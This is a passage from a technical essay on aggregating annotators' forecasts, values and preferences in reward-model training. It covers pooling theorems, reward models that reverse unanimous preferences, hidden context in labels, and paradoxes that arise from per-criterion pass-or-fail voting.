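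2. Suppose each individual considers events E and F equally likely, but the group considers E more likely than F. Let a fair coin decide between a bet on E and a bet against F. Each individual gives this combined bet an even chance of winning, while the group gives it a better one, which contradicts step 1. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the individuals' probabilities for it.
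3. Mixing events at other odds shows that this dependence is linear. Since everyone gives a certain event a probability of 1, the weights add up to 1.
4. Wherever the individuals agree on a probability, the group now agrees with them. Harsanyi's theorem therefore applies to lotteries, and the group's utility is a weighted sum.

The formal proof assumes that events can be divided as finely as one likes. A theorem by the mathematician Lyapunov then guarantees that some events can replace the coin.

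Gilboa and colleagues also had a political reason to look for a positive result. They argue that if pooling preferences were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from representing the minority. In their view, the impossibility theorems provide no such excuse because the theorems assume an implausible version of the Pareto principle.

Still, their theorem leaves the choice of weights open, and that choice can decide which response wins. In the sibling example, if Annotator 1 has a belief weight of v and a value weight of w, with the rest going to Annotator 2, response A is worth

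0.8 × (2v − 1) × (2w − 1).

With equal weights, the group's value for A is 0, so B wins. If Annotator 1 has 90% of the weight on both forecasts and values, A's value is about 0.51, and A wins. If the group takes all its forecasts from Annotator 1 and all its values from Annotator 2, A's value is −0.8, although each annotator values A at 0.8. The theorem permits all three ways of weighting the annotators.

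The restricted condition also allows some doubtful agreements. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people may agree on a probability only because they have different private information, a problem known as "complementary ignorance".

### Averaging or multiplying probabilities

A group that averages probabilities also has trouble learning from new information. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows this with a variant of the duel in which the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins, −2 if the second wins and 0 if nobody fights. There are three possible states, and the first man wins only in state 1.

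| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Now both men learn that the second man has no better weapon. If the group averages their probabilities and then updates by Bayes' rule, the first man's chance of winning becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The duel is then worth about 0.08, which is better than no duel. But if each man updates first and the group then averages, the chance is only about 0.72 and the duel is worth −0.19, which is worse than no duel, so the group's decision depends on whether it averages before or after updating.

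Geometric pooling avoids this. With equal weights, the group takes the square root of the product of the two men's probabilities for each state, then rescales the results to add to 1. The ratio of the group's probabilities for any two states depends only on the men's ratios for those states. Learning that a third state is impossible changes none of these ratios, so both orders give the first man a chance of about 0.80 and the duel a value of about 0.01.

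Dietrich proves that pooling values linearly and beliefs geometrically is the only method that meets three conditions:

- When everyone learns the same information, the group's preferences change as Bayes' rule requires.
- When all individuals have identical beliefs about everything, the group respects their unanimous indifference.
- Small changes in individual preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

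The theorem excludes the case of exactly two states, and its basic form holds the individuals' values fixed. If values can change, the weights may depend on them but not on beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues' condition applies to one set of preferences at a time, so it allows the weights to change whenever someone's beliefs do.

A group that violates Bayes' rule can't reliably carry out its own plans, and others can manipulate its decisions by delaying information. Dietrich avoids these problems, but does so by applying the Pareto principle even less often than Gilboa and colleagues do. Dietrich conjectures, but does not prove, that a rule satisfying both Bayes' rule and Gilboa and colleagues' stronger condition would have to copy one person's beliefs.

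Geometric pooling also depends on how finely someone divides the possible outcomes. The two annotators in the sibling example give c probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which pool to 0.5. Suppose the developers divide reconciliation into quick and slow. Annotator 1 gives these probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and Annotator 2 gives them 0.09 and 0.81. Neither annotator has changed their probability for c, but its pooled probability rises to about 0.63. Under linear pooling it stays at 0.5. Dietrich accepts that this counts in favour of linear pooling, but replies that real people often do change their probabilities when someone points out finer possibilities, so linear pooling isn't stable in practice either.

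Neither formula handles private information well. Suppose two annotators start with even odds that a piece of advice will help, and each then learns a different, independent fact that raises the probability to 0.8. Someone who knew both facts would put the probability at about 0.94, but both linear and geometric pooling give 0.8. Mongin and Pivato argue that society should try to infer what people know from their probabilities instead of pooling those probabilities mechanically. In annotation, this is a reason to ask annotators what their forecasts are based on.

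### People who reserve judgment

The theorems so far assume that everyone assigns one precise probability to each event, but many people would only give a range. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study people who consider a set of probabilities plausible. Such a person judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Otherwise the person withholds that judgment.

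The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't account for withheld judgments, so Kurata and Nakamura examine a counterpart they call Pareto*. Under Pareto*, if no individual judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group must not do so either.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for Ann's good state. At 0.8, the reform is worth 10 to Ann. At 0.2, it is worth 10 to Bob. The reform is therefore better for each of them at some plausible probability, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good. Under Pareto*, the group cannot judge the status quo to be at least as good either. But the reform's average utility is −20 in both states, so a group that averages utilities must prefer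 the status quo whatever probabilities it assigns to the states.

Ann and Bob share the same set of beliefs, but their agreement is still spurious because they rely on different members of the set. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when people's values are sufficiently diverse, Pareto* requires the group either to count only the values of people who all hold the same single, precise belief or to adopt one person's values alone. The ordinary Pareto principle is less demanding because it lets the group count everyone's values as long as at least one probability distribution is plausible to all of them.

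Kurata and Nakamura propose two weaker conditions. Common-Taste Pareto* applies only when the individuals do not disagree about the values of the relevant outcomes. Exchange Pareto* allows some disagreement about values, but applies only if one can pick a plausible belief from each person's set such that everyone prefers Y to X under all the beliefs picked, including other people's. Ann and Bob do not meet this condition because no belief makes both of them prefer the reform. Ann prefers it only if the probability of her good state exceeds 0.7, and Bob only if that probability is below 0.3.

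The two conditions have the same consequences. The group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If we pick one plausible belief from each person, the group's set of plausible beliefs must contain some weighted average of those picked. The group must therefore consider a belief plausible if everyone in it does.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) considers people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own values, so each has a set of plausible utility functions. If everyone is sure that some outcome is better than some other, Pareto* no longer leads to dictatorship. For each combination of individuals' plausible utility functions, the group must consider some weighted sum of them plausible. This suggests that indecision alone does not cause the earlier impossibility, which arises when people with opposed values can also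 rely on different beliefs.

A reward model cannot follow Pareto* in every case. If all annotators withhold judgment about how two responses compare, Pareto* forbids the group to rate either as at least as good as the other. But a reward model gives every response a number, so it always rates at least one of the two as at least as good as the other, and if their scores are equal, it rates both that way.

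### Pooled forecasts and pooled values in annotation

The assumptions of these theorems fit one possible way of collecting labels, although the theorems are not about annotators. Developers could ask annotators how likely a response is to have various effects and how good each effect would be, pool the probabilities and the values separately, and score the response by its pooled expected value. If annotators differ in both their probabilities and their values, and no single annotator determines the pooled result, this method can reverse a ranking they all agree on.

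The theorems don't show how often this would happen in practice. With simple averages, however, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. For each response,

average of the annotators' expected values = pooled expected value + sum of the covariances.

Each possible effect has its own covariance, which is positive if annotators who consider the effect more likely also tend to value it more highly. In the sibling example, the covariances for the end of contact and for reconciliation are both 0.4, and their sum is the 0.8 that A loses when the developers pool forecasts and values separately. If annotators agree on the forecasts or on the values, every covariance is zero and the two methods give the same score. Annotators prone to wishful thinking would produce positive covariances and make reversals more likely.

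Separate forecasts also let developers correct a reward when they learn something new. Suppose good evidence shows that letters like this one end contact in nine cases out of ten, and both annotators accept it. Annotator 2 would then switch to B. The separately pooled score for A would stay at 0, below B's 0.3. Developers who kept only the overall labels would still have two votes for A, and would have to ask Annotator 2 again to learn that their vote had changed.

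## What a reward model learns from unanimous overall labels

When developers train a reward model on overall labels, they pool the annotators without choosing a voting rule. The pooling happens in the formula that fits the rewards, which is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ at

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

If both responses have the same reward, each has a 50% chance. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Each label then adds a loss of

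log(1 + exp(−lead)),

where the lead is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. Training looks for the rewards with the smallest total loss. A label costs 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points, 0.69 if the two are tied, and 2.13 if the preferred response trails by two points.

When annotators disagree, their labels push the rewards in opposite directions. If three quarters of them prefer y, the loss on that pair is lowest when y's reward is higher by log 3 (about 1.1), because the model then predicts a 75% chance that an annotator prefers y. If everyone prefers y, a larger lead always lowers the loss. Unanimous labels should therefore be the easiest for the model to match, though this depends on how freely it can set its rewards.

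### When every response has its own score

Suppose first that training can give each response any reward, whatever the others receive, and that the data cover every pair equally often. The fitted rewards then rank responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give has two steps:

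1. Raising one response's reward slightly changes the total loss in proportion to the difference between its predicted and actual win rates. At the minimum, the two rates must therefore be equal for every response.
2. A response's predicted win rate rises with its reward. The response with the higher actual win rate therefore has the higher reward.

The learned reward respects unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone prefers response D to response C. Anyone who prefers C to a third response must also prefer D to it, so D does at least as well as C against every other response. D also wins every direct comparison with C, so it has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher reward.

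For example, suppose two thirds of the annotators rank four responses A, B, D, C from best to worst, while the other third rank them D, C, B, A. The two groups agree only that D is better than C. A is preferred to a randomly chosen alternative 67% of the time, B and D 56% each, and C 22%, so D gets a much higher reward than C. However, B and D get equal rewards although two thirds of the annotators prefer B to D, because the Borda score depends on comparisons with all the other responses, not just the one between B and D.

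Many developers replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the example, this gives A, B, D, C, which also respects the unanimous preference. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) recommend this step in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* because the fitted rewards then agree with the majority on every pair whenever any ranking can do so.

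Xiao and colleagues also point out that usually only one annotator labels each comparison. Developers can't tell from such data whether all annotators would share the preference or only a narrow majority would.

### When the reward depends on shared features

A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has labelled, so it computes each reward from features of the response instead of storing a separate score for every response. Changing how much one feature counts therefore changes many rewards at once. In the simplest version, the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Developers get such a model if they train only a final layer on top of a frozen language model, though they often train the rest of the model as well.

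Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward of this kind can rank a unanimously preferred response below its rival. A version of the four-response example shows how. Let the two features be formality and detail. The majority gives formality a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 2. The minority gives formality a weight of −1 and doesn't care about detail. These weights produce the rankings above if the responses have the following features:

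| | Formality | Detail | Win rate | Reward with free scores | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 67% | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 56% | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 56% | 1.14 | −0.001 |

Both columns of rewards come from the same labels and the same loss, with C's reward set to 0. With free scores, D's reward is more than a point above C's. The linear fit gives formality a weight of 0.33 and detail a weight of 0.21. D is slightly less formal than C and slightly more detailed, so its reward in the linear fit is just below C's.

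The reversal happens because C and D are almost identical. The other five pairs differ by at least one full point in some feature, so the weights strongly affect how well the model fits them. C and D differ by a hundredth of a point in each feature, and ranking them incorrectly adds less than 0.001 to the loss. To rank them correctly, the model would have to give detail at least as much weight as formality, and it would then fit the other pairs less well.

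A gap of 0.001 hardly matters by itself, but the same weights also apply to new responses, and the error grows with the distance from C. A response with a formality of −1 and a detail of 1 gets a reward of −0.12, even though every annotator would prefer it to C.

The theorem covers much more than the Bradley-Terry loss. Ge and colleagues consider any loss that depends on the loser's reward minus the winner's and that meets two conditions:

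- The loss can fall below its value at a tie. Otherwise the model could minimise the loss by giving every response the same reward.
- The loss is convex, meaning that each further point of error costs at least as much as the one before. It must also either never fall as the error grows or be strictly convex, meaning that each further point costs more.

The theorem by Ge and colleagues covers a class of losses that includes the Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential losses. For every loss in this class, there is some set of responses, features and annotators for which the fitted linear reward reverses a unanimous preference. The theorem assumes that the developers know every annotator's full ranking and that a linear reward can reproduce each ranking individually, so the failure doesn't come from scarce data or from annotators whose preferences are too complicated for the model. The proof gives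 incorrect weights for one group, but the theorem still holds once they are corrected.

Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that chooses a linear reward using only the direction of each majority will sometimes reverse a preference that all annotators share. Sometimes no linear reward can match all the majority preferences, so the rule has to reverse at least one. The majority directions don't show which preferences are unanimous. Whichever linear reward the rule chooses, a possible group of annotators could produce the same majorities and all agree on a preference that the reward reverses.

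These are existence results, and they leave open how often reward models reverse unanimous preferences in practice.

### Richer models and repairs

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that using a more flexible model doesn't guarantee unanimity either. The failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, even with only three annotators and two features. Their construction needs more responses as the degree rises, from 14 for degree three to 112 for degree ten. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and weights within certain bounds. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

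Hollender and Kraiczy also show that a reward model can misrank responses even when annotators don't disagree. Suppose a single annotator cares mostly about detail and only slightly about formality, but the responses in the training data differ greatly in formality and hardly at all in detail. If training limits the total size of the weights, the model minimizes its loss by putting almost all of the weight on formality. It can then misrank two responses that differ mainly in detail. Disagreement among annotators has a similar effect without an explicit limit, because large score differences increase the loss on labels that favor the lower-scored response.

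This explanation suggests changing the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity, even for unseen responses, if the differences between compared responses in feature space all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. The proof also requires that at least two annotators have different priorities and that the loss meets some mild conditions, which the Bradley-Terry loss does.

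Developers can rescale the differences to equal length. In the four-response example, this alone puts D back above C. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons.

Another approach, from Ge and colleagues, imposes unanimity directly. They fill the ranking from the top. For each place, they consider the responses that a linear reward can put there while keeping every unanimous pair in the agreed order, and choose the one that beats the most others by majority vote. Such a reward always exists under their assumption that a linear reward can reproduce each annotator's ranking, because any annotator's own ranking keeps the unanimous pairs in order.

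Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They add a separate small correction to the linear reward of each training response, and require the corrected rewards to match every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. They then look for the linear weights that need the smallest corrections and that produce the fewest or mildest errors when the corrections are removed. New responses have no corrections, so only the linear part is useful after training.

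Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on rankings in which groups of five people each ordered four AI-written statements about a question. They used 500 questions and described each statement by 768 fixed features. The table gives the share of preferences that each linear reward reversed:

| | Bradley-Terry | Method with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
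| All of these | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Judging from the percentages, about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, so unanimity is fairly common in groups of five. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed few of these preferences and more often overrode divided majorities. Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same rankings they had used for fitting, so the results don't show how either method performs on new statements. A reward model that adjusts its features during training might also behave differently.

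*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first arises when the features can't distinguish responses that annotators rank differently, and the second when the pooled preferences don't fit any set of scores, for instance because majorities form a cycle. More detailed features reduce the first part but tend to increase the second, because they separate responses that a coarser model would treat as identical. In tests on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total loss from both parts was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

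Despite this trade-off, unanimity is not a reason to keep features coarse. Rewards that follow the Borda score respect unanimous preferences even when majorities form cycles. But if coarse features do not distinguish two responses, the model has to give them equal rewards even when everyone prefers one of them.

### What the labels leave out

Even a reward model that matches every unanimous label doesn't learn why the annotators agreed. As *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the model receives only the resulting choice.

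In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, a passing mistake, and the standard the annotator applied. One widely used dataset, for instance, combines comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness. When a single reward model is trained on both, its input does not include which standard produced each label.

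Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users gain 1 point of value each when the chatbot omits this information and the other 20% lose 10 points each, omitting it lowers average value by 1.2 points per user. But the response that omits it is preferred in four labels out of five, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it about 1.4 higher than the response that includes it.

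Unanimity rules out this kind of error, because a response that is better for everyone is also better on average. But unanimous labels don't show why the annotators agree. The loss depends only on how many annotators prefer each response in each pair. If two groups give identical labels for different reasons, any given set of rewards has the same loss for both groups, and the same training procedure produces the same reward model.

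In the sibling example, the two annotators preferred the frank letter for opposite reasons. Two annotators who expected and wanted reconciliation would have produced the same labels and therefore the same reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response, so that a wide range can reveal hidden context. The model detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the combined dataset. But this method relies on disagreement in the labels, and unanimous labels contain no sign that the reasons behind them conflict.

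### Brevity and a warning

The missing reasons begin to matter when the model scores a new kind of response. Suppose one response in every training pair is brief and contains a safety warning, while the other is long and contains none. All annotators prefer the brief response. The reward model is linear, with a weight b for brevity and a weight w for the warning, and each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

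In every pair, the preferred response leads by b + w, so each label has a loss of

log(1 + exp(−(b + w))).

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights b and w, so a small increase in either lowers it by the same amount. If both weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent, they stay equal. If training stops when each reaches 2, a brief response without a warning and a long response with one both score 2.

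The model would predict an even split between those two responses, whatever the annotators think of them. These three groups would all produce the same training labels:

| | Value of brevity | Value of a warning | Share preferring the long response with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cares only about warnings | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 90% care only about brevity | 2 | 0 | 10% |
| 10% care only about warnings | 0 | 2 | |
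| Half like brevity and dislike warnings | 3 | −1 | 50% |
| Half like warnings and dislike brevity | −1 | 3 | |

The second and third rows describe one group, and the last two describe another. The prediction is correct only for the last group, and only by coincidence. Even for that group, the model is misleading about warnings. It adds 2 points to any response that includes one, although half the annotators think a warning makes a response worse.

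More labels of the same kind would not help, however many annotators provide them. Weights of 4 for brevity and 0 for the warning fit the data exactly as well as weights of 2 and 2. So do weights of 6 and −2, which would penalise warnings even though every preferred response contained one.

The tie depends on the units, so it isn't a neutral compromise either. If brevity ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the same training procedure would give it twice the weight of the warning, and the brief response without a warning would score four times as much as the long response with one. A real reward model starts from a trained language model rather than two zero weights, so how it scores these responses will depend on how that language model represents the two features.

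Comparisons that separate the features would determine their relative weights. If annotators compared a brief response without a warning to a long response with one, and 90% chose the first, the best fit would make b larger than w by log 9, or about 2.2. However, developers can collect such comparisons only for features they have thought of.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. A robot arm should learn to pick up a box large enough to hold toys, but every comparison pairs a large red box with a small blue one. A reward model can fit the labels perfectly by relying on colour, and may later score a small red box above a large blue one.

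One solution is to attach a short written reason to each label, such as "because it picks up the large box". Training then encourages the model to predict the preference from features related to that reason rather than from other differences between the two options. This made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when the link between features such as size and colour changed after training.

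The method assumes that each stated reason identifies what should count. This assumption suits a single user with a clear goal. But if one annotator praised a response for its warning and another preferred it despite the warning, developers would still need to decide whose reason should count.

### Which reversals are errors

The literature on reward models treats every violation of unanimity as a defect. But Mongin's argument implies that a unanimous ranking may deserve no support when the reasons behind it conflict. Both direct repairs impose every unanimous preference in the training data, even spurious ones. In the sibling example, they would rank the frank letter above the advice to wait, because both annotators chose it. Fitting a spurious preference may also change a linear model's weights so that it ranks other pairs less accurately.

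Even so, Mongin's argument does not excuse the reversals that Ge and colleagues found. The reasons do conflict in the four-response example, since the minority prefers D only because it is less formal, while the majority counts this against it. An observer who agreed with the majority that formality is good and with the minority that detail doesn't matter would have grounds to rank C above D. But the reward model did not reach its ranking by weighing these reasons. If D differed from C by 0.1 in each feature instead of 0.01, all annotators would give the same labels for the same reasons, yet the fitted reward would rank D above C. The ranking depends on the size of the difference, which has nothing to do with whether the reasons conflict.

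Both groups' weights favour D over C, so any average of those weights does too, however much each group counts. The weights from the linear fit don't, so the model's ranking isn't a compromise between the annotators' values either.

Some reversals are clearly errors, whether or not one accepts Mongin's argument, because the annotators' reasons don't conflict. This happens when there is only one annotator, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's example, when all annotators share the same reasons, or when they have different reasons that nobody disputes. For example, if some annotators like brevity, others like warnings, and nobody dislikes either, no one has given a reason to prefer a long response without a warning.

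Hollender and Kraiczy give a similar case in which the voters are criteria instead of people. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can receive a higher reward. If helpfulness and toxicity are the only criteria, neither supports that ranking.

When annotators' reasons conflict, a developer might be justified in departing from their unanimous ranking, but would need evidence about those reasons. Overall labels contain no such evidence, so a reward model trained only on them cannot distinguish spurious agreement from genuine agreement. If it reverses a spurious preference, it does so by accident and could just as easily reverse a genuine one.

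## Pass-or-fail criteria and the unanimous verdict they can overturn

Per-criterion labels record some of the reasons that overall labels leave out. In the simplest case, each annotator marks a response as pass or fail on each criterion, and the combination rule turns these verdicts into an overall pass or fail. Criterion-first pooling bases the result on stated reasons, but it can pass a response that every annotator would fail. A stricter voting threshold prevents this for some combination rules, but no reasonable way of pooling the criteria prevents it for others.

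### The doctrinal paradox

Courts can run into a milder form of this problem, the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) illustrate it with a contract case in *The Many as One*. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
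| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant loses if the court votes on each issue and then applies the law, but wins if the judges vote directly on liability. Both methods have merits, and in *The One and the Many* (1993) Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges facing the paradox hold a "metavote" on which to use. Annotators usually don't get such a vote, because developers choose the method before labelling starts.

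Kornhauser and Sager think a group can sometimes decide without looking at its members' reasons. When three friends pick a restaurant, it's enough to count who wants to go where, even if one cares about the food and another about the walk. Kornhauser and Sager call such choices preferences. Each person has the final say on their own preferences, but a judgment is right or wrong by a standard outside the person who makes it. Whether a response is accurate is a judgment, so the paradox is harder to dismiss for pass-or-fail criteria than for preferences.

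### List and Pettit's theorem

The paradox might seem to be a quirk of majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that it affects a much wider class of rules. Their theorem concerns two or more people who judge at least two basic statements, such as "the response is accurate" and "the response is safe", as well as the statement that both are true and the negation of that statement. It places three conditions on the pooling rule:

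- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group treats all statements alike. If exactly the same people accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither, and the same pattern of support always has the same result.

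Rational judgments are complete (they include each statement or its negation), consistent (they never include both) and deductively closed (they include every statement under consideration that follows from them). No aggregation rule that meets all three conditions on such rules always gives the group rational judgments.

Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. If a group has an even number of members, and half accept "accurate" while the other half accept "not accurate", both statements have equal support, so the group must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

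Suppose the number of people is odd and at least three. One person considers the response both accurate and safe, another considers it only accurate, and a third considers it only safe. Half of the remaining people consider it both, and half neither. The statements "accurate", "safe" and "not both" then have the same number of supporters, namely two of the first three people and half of the rest. The group can't accept all three statements, because they can't all be true. It can't reject all three either, because it would then hold that the response is inaccurate, unsafe, and both accurate and safe.

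This theorem does not rule out criterion-first pooling, which gives up systematicity because the group never votes on the overall verdict. List and Pettit call this approach the priority strategy, since it gives some statements priority over others.

They also describe a condition on the judgments themselves that makes majority voting safe. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as that person's. Annotators who differ only in strictness would meet this condition, because a lenient annotator would pass everything a stricter one passes. The condition would fail if each annotator objected to something different.

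### A verdict that nobody supports

In the contract case, at least one judge agreed with the result of voting on the issues. This is always true with two necessary conditions and majority voting, because two majorities of the same panel must share a member. Three majorities need not share one, so with three conditions the vote on the issues can produce a result that every judge rejects.

Suppose three annotators judge a response about painkillers. It passes only if it is accurate, safe and relevant. Annotator 1 finds its long account of pharmacology irrelevant, Annotator 2 thinks the stated dose is wrong, and Annotator 3 thinks the response should have sent the user to a pharmacist.

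| | Accurate | Safe | Relevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |
| Annotator 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| Annotator 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Fail |
| Majority of the column | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fail |

Each criterion has a majority of two to one, so criterion-first pooling passes the response. All three annotators fail it.

List and Pettit had already published a table with this pattern, about workers who consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, but they used it as another illustration of the general paradox. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, treated it as a separate problem. In his version, three judges must decide whether a defendant had a duty of care, acted negligently and thereby caused damage. Nehring finds the ordinary paradox less troubling, because a group that considers reasons may well reach a different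 decision from one that only counts verdicts. Overriding a unanimous verdict is harder to defend, since it violates the Pareto principle.

The three-by-three pattern is fairly rare if annotators' verdicts are independent. Suppose each annotator has a 90% chance of passing each criterion. With three annotators and three necessary criteria, there is about a 0.3% chance that every annotator fails the response even though a majority passes it on each criterion. With ten necessary criteria, the chance is about 13%, because each annotator is likely to object to something and the objections seldom coincide. Real verdicts are unlikely to be independent, and if annotators differ mainly in strictness, the conflict will be rarer.

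Whether these reversals are mistakes depends on where the objections come from. If the response meets all ten criteria and each objection is a random error, the majorities correct the errors and the unanimous verdict is wrong. Nehring excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows everyone else's judgments and still disagrees.

### A threshold that removes the conflict

When all K criteria are necessary, a stricter threshold prevents the conflict. The group should pass a criterion only if more than a share 1 − 1/K of the annotators pass it. The proof takes two lines:

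1. If the group passes every criterion, fewer than 1/K of the annotators fail each one, so fewer than K × 1/K, or 100%, fail any of them. Somebody therefore passes the response.
2. If every annotator passes the response, every criterion has unanimous support, so the group passes it too.

With three criteria, each needs support from more than two thirds of the annotators. In the painkiller table, each has support from exactly two thirds, so the group would fail the response.

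The threshold rises with the number of criteria, from more than 80% support on each of five criteria to more than 90% on each of ten. Once there are at least as many criteria as annotators, each criterion needs unanimous support, so any annotator can fail a response by objecting on one criterion. In the ten-criterion example, majority voting on each criterion passes about 75% of responses, while the stricter threshold passes about 4% because all thirty verdicts must be favourable. If some of the objections are slips, a panel using the stricter threshold will reject many good responses.

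### When some of the criteria are enough

Many combination rules let a response pass without meeting every criterion, for example if it meets three out of four. Nehring's main results, which classify such rules, rely on two definitions.

A pooling rule is *separable* if the group's verdict on each criterion depends only on the annotators' verdicts on that criterion. Nehring's definition also requires that additional pass verdicts never turn a pass into a fail, and that the group follows any unanimous verdict on a criterion. Thresholds can still differ between criteria, and some annotators can count for more than others.

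A combination rule is *monotone* if meeting another criterion never turns an overall pass into a fail. Nehring also assumes that every criterion can change the overall verdict.

If a response needs to meet two of three criteria to pass, an odd number of annotators voting by majority on each criterion cannot overturn a unanimous verdict, because at least one annotator always agrees with the group's result. If the majorities pass two criteria, those two majorities share an annotator, who passes both criteria and therefore the response. If the majorities fail two criteria, they likewise share an annotator who fails both and therefore fails the response.

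A guarantee of one supporter is still weak. Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B on three criteria, and each prefers overall the response they favor on more criteria. Two annotators favor A on all three. The other three each favor A on a different criterion and B on the remaining two. B wins the overall vote three to two, even though A wins every criterion by the same margin. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, which political scientists usually describe using parties and policy issues instead of responses and criteria.

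With four criteria, even a unanimous verdict can be overturned. Suppose a response passes if it meets at least three of the criteria a, b, c and d.

| | a | b | c | d | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fail |
| Annotator 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |
| Annotator 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Fail |
| Majority of the column | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |

A majority of annotators accepts each of a, b and c, which is enough for a pass, although each annotator accepts only two criteria. Their only shared objection is to d, and that alone would not fail the response.

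A stricter threshold no longer helps, because it can overturn unanimous passes instead of unanimous fails. If a criterion counts as met only when all three annotators accept it, the group correctly fails this response. But suppose the annotators instead accept {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}. Each annotator passes the response, but the group fails it because only a has unanimous support.

The same conflict arises when a pass requires any L of K criteria. Suppose each annotator accepts all but one of the same L criteria and no others, with the exceptions spread evenly. Every annotator's verdict is then a fail, but each of the L criteria is accepted by a share 1 − 1/L of annotators, so the threshold must be at least that high to stop the group from accepting them all. Now suppose every annotator accepts the same L − 1 criteria and one of the remaining K − L + 1, with those choices spread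 evenly. Every verdict is then a pass, but each remaining criterion has a share of only 1/(K − L + 1). The group has to accept at least one of them to pass, so the threshold can't be higher than that.

For two of three criteria, the lower and upper limits on the threshold are both one half, which is why majority voting works. For three of four, the threshold would have to be at least two thirds and at most one half, so no threshold works. Nehring shows that using different thresholds for different criteria doesn't help, because the same limits apply to their average, and giving annotators unequal weights doesn't help either. If K is at least four and L is neither 1 nor K, every separable rule that isn't dictatorial can overturn a unanimous verdict.

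### Which combination rules are safe

The counting rules are special cases of a broader theorem. A set of criteria is decisive if meeting all of them guarantees a pass, or failing all of them guarantees a fail, and no smaller subset does the same. Majority voting on each criterion never overturns a unanimous verdict if and only if no decisive set has more than two criteria. This is because any two majorities share at least one annotator, while three or more may have no annotator common to all of them.

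Only a few monotone rules qualify, and none uses more than four criteria. One such rule passes a response that is either accurate and well sourced, or candid about its uncertainty and helpful about where else to look.

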